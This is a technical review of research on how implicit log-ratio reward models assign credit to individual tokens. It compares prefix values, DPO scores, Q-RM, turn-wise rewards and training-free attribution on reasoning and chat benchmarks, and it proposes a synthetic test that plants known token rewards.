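*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* argues that log-ratio models should do badly here because training constrains only the total reward for a finished response. With unlimited data on every response, the log-ratio's normalization would determine how that total is divided among tokens, but the study's training set has only two solutions per problem. A model can therefore move credit from the last line of a solution to the first without changing the training loss, provided it adjusts the probabilities of tokens that appear in neither solution and no probability has to exceed 1.

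The proposed remedy is to train a score for every prefix. After t tokens, the score is

(beta / t) · Σ log(π(v | s) / π_ref(v | s)),

where the sum runs over the tokens so far. The loss pushes this score above 5 at every prefix of a correct solution and below −5 at every prefix of an incorrect one. Each prefix thus inherits the label of the finished solution. A sound first line sometimes gets a bad label because of a later slip, but over many solutions the labels reflect how often the model finishes correctly from that point.

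This prefix value depends on the policy that continues the text, as do the scores that Rashid and colleagues learn from inherited preference labels. The trained scores are also not probabilities. With the study's beta of 10, keeping the score at 5 would require tokens to be, on average, about 1.65 times as likely as under the reference model. That is impossible where the reference model is nearly certain of the next token, as it often is in this study.

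The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench. Q-RM is an explicit token-level reward model, and the implicit process reward model uses the method of Yuan and colleagues.

| Base model | DPO reward model | Implicit process reward model | Q-RM | Prefix values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
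| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

Prefix training makes all four base models better at locating errors, though its lead over DPO falls from 11.3 points on the smallest Qwen model to 3.2 on the largest. Q-RM comes within a point of prefix training on three of the four.

The results also depend on the scoring rule, which for these figures is within-step totals. With running totals, the usual rule, the three log-ratio methods score 23.2, 23.8 and 32.1 on Qwen3-0.6B. Prefix training still scores highest, but it does best with a rule that measures the change across a step, which the loss does not directly train.

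The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions. With Qwen3-0.6B, the average accuracy of the chosen solutions was 26.3% for DPO, 25.1% for the implicit process reward model and 28.1% for prefix values. With Qwen3-8B, it was 46.7%, 46.7% and 46.8%. The three Qwen3-8B models rank solutions about equally well but differ in how well they locate errors, as one would expect if a solution's total reward does not determine the rewards of its tokens. Part of the difference may come from format, because the ranked solutions resemble the training data, unlike those in ProcessBench.

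Giving more weight to early prefixes in the loss raised Qwen3-0.6B's F1 for finding errors from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered its accuracy in choosing among solutions to MATH-500 mathematics problems from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving more weight to late prefixes had the opposite effects, so the scores that are best for finding errors are not the best for choosing an answer.

Another experiment tested single tokens. The researchers cut solutions at random points, added each of the five most likely next tokens and had the model finish the solution, which gave 2,500 continuations. The prefix score predicted the final result moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The change in score from the added token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the result.

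One continuation is a noisy measure of a token's effect, so even perfect scores would correlate only weakly with it. If tokens typically changed the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the correlation would be about 0.1. But with 2,500 continuations, the standard error is about 0.02, so a correlation of 0.1 should have been detectable.

None of this evidence concerns a person's tastes, because an automatic checker supplied the training labels and ProcessBench tests only whether the mathematics is right. A model could also find every error without measuring any reward correctly, since it would only need to score the first mistake below a threshold and could give the other tokens almost any scores above it.

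### Ranking reworded responses

If token scores add up to the wrong total, at least one of them is wrong, so checking whether the totals rank responses correctly is a useful minimum test. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare log-ratio rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. The two kinds can share a starting model, training data and loss.

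An explicit reward model scores a response as u·h, where h is the model's representation of the response and u is a list of learned weights. Suppose, for simplicity, that training the model to favour y₁ over y₂ changes only u. The score of a new response with representation h then changes in proportion to h·(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the representations of y₁ and y₂. A paraphrase of y₁ usually has a representation close to h₁, so its score rises too.

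A log-ratio depends on the particular tokens in a response. The network computes each next-token probability from the prefix's representation and a separate list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. If all responses are one token long and only these lists change, training on "Yes" over "No" changes only the lists for those two words. If "Sure" and "Nope" never appear in training, their log-ratios stay equal however long training runs. Razin and colleagues prove this and show that log-ratios can rank longer responses in the wrong order, because raising the probability of a preferred word can lower that of a synonym that would fit in the same place.

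Researchers compared explicit reward models with log-ratio models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, trained four small language models to prefer agreement, and then reworded the answers. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On the reworded answers, the explicit models were still perfect, but the log-ratio models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the log-ratio models did worse than simply fail to generalize.

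Tests with six models of up to 8 billion parameters gave less extreme results.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
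| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Log-ratio rewards did better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. They do worse mainly when familiar content is expressed in new words.

Razin and colleagues rule out another explanation, that a log-ratio model has a harder task because it must also learn to write good responses. They used a puzzle about routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The log-ratio model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but generated no valid routes.

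These experiments measure only the ranking of whole responses. A failure on paraphrases shows that some token scores are wrong, because any division of the correct return among the tokens would add up to the correct total. However, even a perfect ranking would not show which division is right.

### Scores that change during training

Token scores also depend on the training checkpoint used to compute them. Zhao and colleagues followed the log-ratios of 200 examples through 15 checkpoints of a DPO run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The scores fluctuated most where the reference model was unsure of the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between its uncertainty and the variance of the log-ratio over the later checkpoints.

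The token weights in Se-DPO, the paper's own method, changed even more during training than the log-ratios. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The weights' correlation with their final values rose from 0.49 to 1, but it had to reach 1 because the last checkpoint was compared with itself. Even scores that stabilize may not reflect what annotators valued.

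Rewards for longer units of text settle faster during training. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds up the log-ratios within each of an assistant's turns in a conversation. In a tutoring example, the first turn, which cleared up an ambiguity, ranked highest from the 20th training step onwards, while the scores of words such as "with" and "please" kept fluctuating. Adding up the log-ratios averages out some noise and cancels the potentials inside the turn, but not those at its start and end.

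Three human experts then agreed on the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The turn scores matched 47 of these 64 choices, and a rescaled version matched 48. Random choices would match about 16. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much larger model that judged the conversations directly, matched 58. A fixed rule, such as always calling the first turn the best, would be a harder baseline than random choice.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to human judgements of credit, but it does not distinguish reward from advantage. A clarifying question may be the best turn because of the answers it makes possible, even if it has little value of its own. The reward model also learned from the results of conversations with a simulated user, and the experts' choices served only to check its scores.

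### Better training without correct credit

Many studies judge token scores by how well a model performs after training with them. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* adds token scores to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same problem. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. In the last column, training also adjusts likely tokens that the model did not pick.

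| Base model | Before reinforcement learning | Final answers only | With DPO scores | With prefix values | Prefix values, more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

DPO scores made two of the four models worse than training on final answers alone. Prefix values improved all four, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. The extra adjustments in the last column rely on one-token changes in score, which barely correlated with success on Qwen3-0.6B. They still raised that model's accuracy from 16.3 to 16.7, so a gain of this size is weak evidence that individual tokens have the right scores.

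Prefix values also need updating as the model learns, because its continuations change. When the researchers updated the reward model on new solutions without correcting for the mix of right and wrong answers, its accuracy fell towards chance and training worsened. Correcting for the mix solved the problem.

Wang and colleagues include a useful control that randomly splits a conversation's reward among its turns. These results are for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with one of their three algorithms.

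| Source of credit | Tutoring accuracy | Document similarity (BLEU) | Medical diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random split among turns | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Token log-ratios | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| Turn totals | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Rescaled turn totals | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Rescaled turn totals, which divide the conversation's actual reward in proportion to the exponentials of the turn scores, did best on all three tasks. But in tutoring, the random split beat both the token scores and the plain turn totals. Without the random split, the small gain from token scores could have looked like evidence of good credit assignment.

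Zhao and colleagues report a larger effect from updating token weights throughout training. Llama-3.2-3B trained with ordinary DPO won 29.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. The model won 30.1% when token weights stayed fixed after the first 4% of training, and 34.2% when they were continually updated. On the harder Arena-Hard test, the win rates were 23.2%, 23.8% and 28.8%.

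They conclude that credit has to be updated as the model changes. However, the fixed weights came from a point in training when log-ratios were still small and noisy, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of updating from the benefit of better weights. TGDPO, which takes its token signals from a model trained beforehand, reached 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 25.4% on Arena-Hard.

Results also varied irregularly with when the updates began. Starting them after 4% of training gave 28.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 22.1% for starting immediately, 22.8% for starting after 20%, and 25.2% for starting after 50%. With a larger Llama model, Se-DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 40.8% to 50.6%, but the average MT-Bench rating fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10. Reward models supplied all the preference labels, so even perfect recovery would have revealed their token rewards rather than a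 person's.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from an existing process reward model. They define a token's influence as the drop in its step's score when a neutral token replaces it. Testing every token separately would be slow, so they approximate the influence by

(gradient of the step's score) · (token's embedding − neutral token's embedding),

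where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. One forward and one backward pass give the influence of every token. If w is a token's share of the total absolute influence in a step with score R, its reward is R + 0.5·w·R.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% accuracy on seven benchmarks with rewards for final answers alone, 50.6% with step scores added, and 53.8% with the token rewards, a gain of 3.2 points over the step scores. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 53.8% depending on the process reward model.

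These rewards are hard to interpret as contributions. A token that lowers the score of a good step still gets a bonus, because the formula ignores the sign of its influence. When Wu and colleagues took the sign into account, accuracy fell to 52.6%. The token rewards also do not add up to the step's score. In a 20-token step with a score of 1, they total 20.5.

The results also depend on the choice of neutral token. A padding token gave 53.8%, an embedding of zeros 51.4%, and a token that marks the end of a turn 50.3%, slightly below step scores alone. Each choice defines the step's value without the original token differently. Replacing one token at a time can also miss contributions that tokens share. If a step gives the same correct figure twice, replacing either copy may leave the step's score unchanged, so both get an influence near zero. Shuffling the shares within each step would test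 whether the gain depends on which tokens receive them.

### A test with planted rewards

In a more direct test, researchers would choose the token rewards themselves. They would simulate a Bradley-Terry judge that compares responses by their returns, train a model on its judgments, and check the learned scores against the rewards they chose. Marklund and Van Roy's simulation of a robot on a grid worked this way, but it used segments with different starting points, which preference data for text normally lack.

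A small artificial language with ten tokens and five-token responses would have 100,000 possible responses, 11,111 unfinished prefixes and 111,110 token rewards. A computer could calculate every return, advantage and prefix value exactly, so researchers could see which of these quantities the learned scores approach as the number of verdicts grows.

The test would need at least two sets of planted rewards that differ only by potential shaping. No method that learns only from verdicts could tell them apart. In the toy language, opening with a is worth 1 more than opening with b under the original rewards and 7 less under one shaped version, so any single estimate of that gap must be wrong by at least 4 for one of them. If the researchers planted only the original rewards, a method whose built-in biases happened to match those rewards would appear to have recovered them from the data.

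The scoring should also treat each possible target separately. A perfectly trained DPO model's log-ratios could be badly wrong as estimates of the planted rewards and still be exactly right as advantages for its reference model and beta. Holding the planted rewards fixed while changing the reference model, beta or the writer of the training responses would then show which scores depend on the judge's rewards and which on the training setup.

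An artificial language leaves out pretraining, which may be the best reason to hope that a model will assign credit to tokens sensibly. A second version of the test could use ordinary text and rewards that a program can compute, such as 1 for each correct figure and −0.5 for each hedge. The penalty would fall on the hedge in one condition and on the full stop that ends its sentence in the other. Each text would have the same total reward in both conditions, so if a pretrained model assigned the penalty to the hedge in both, that would reflect a bias in the model. To learn whether people share that bias, researchers would have to ask them about the words directly and specify whether to judge each word by itself or by what it leads to.
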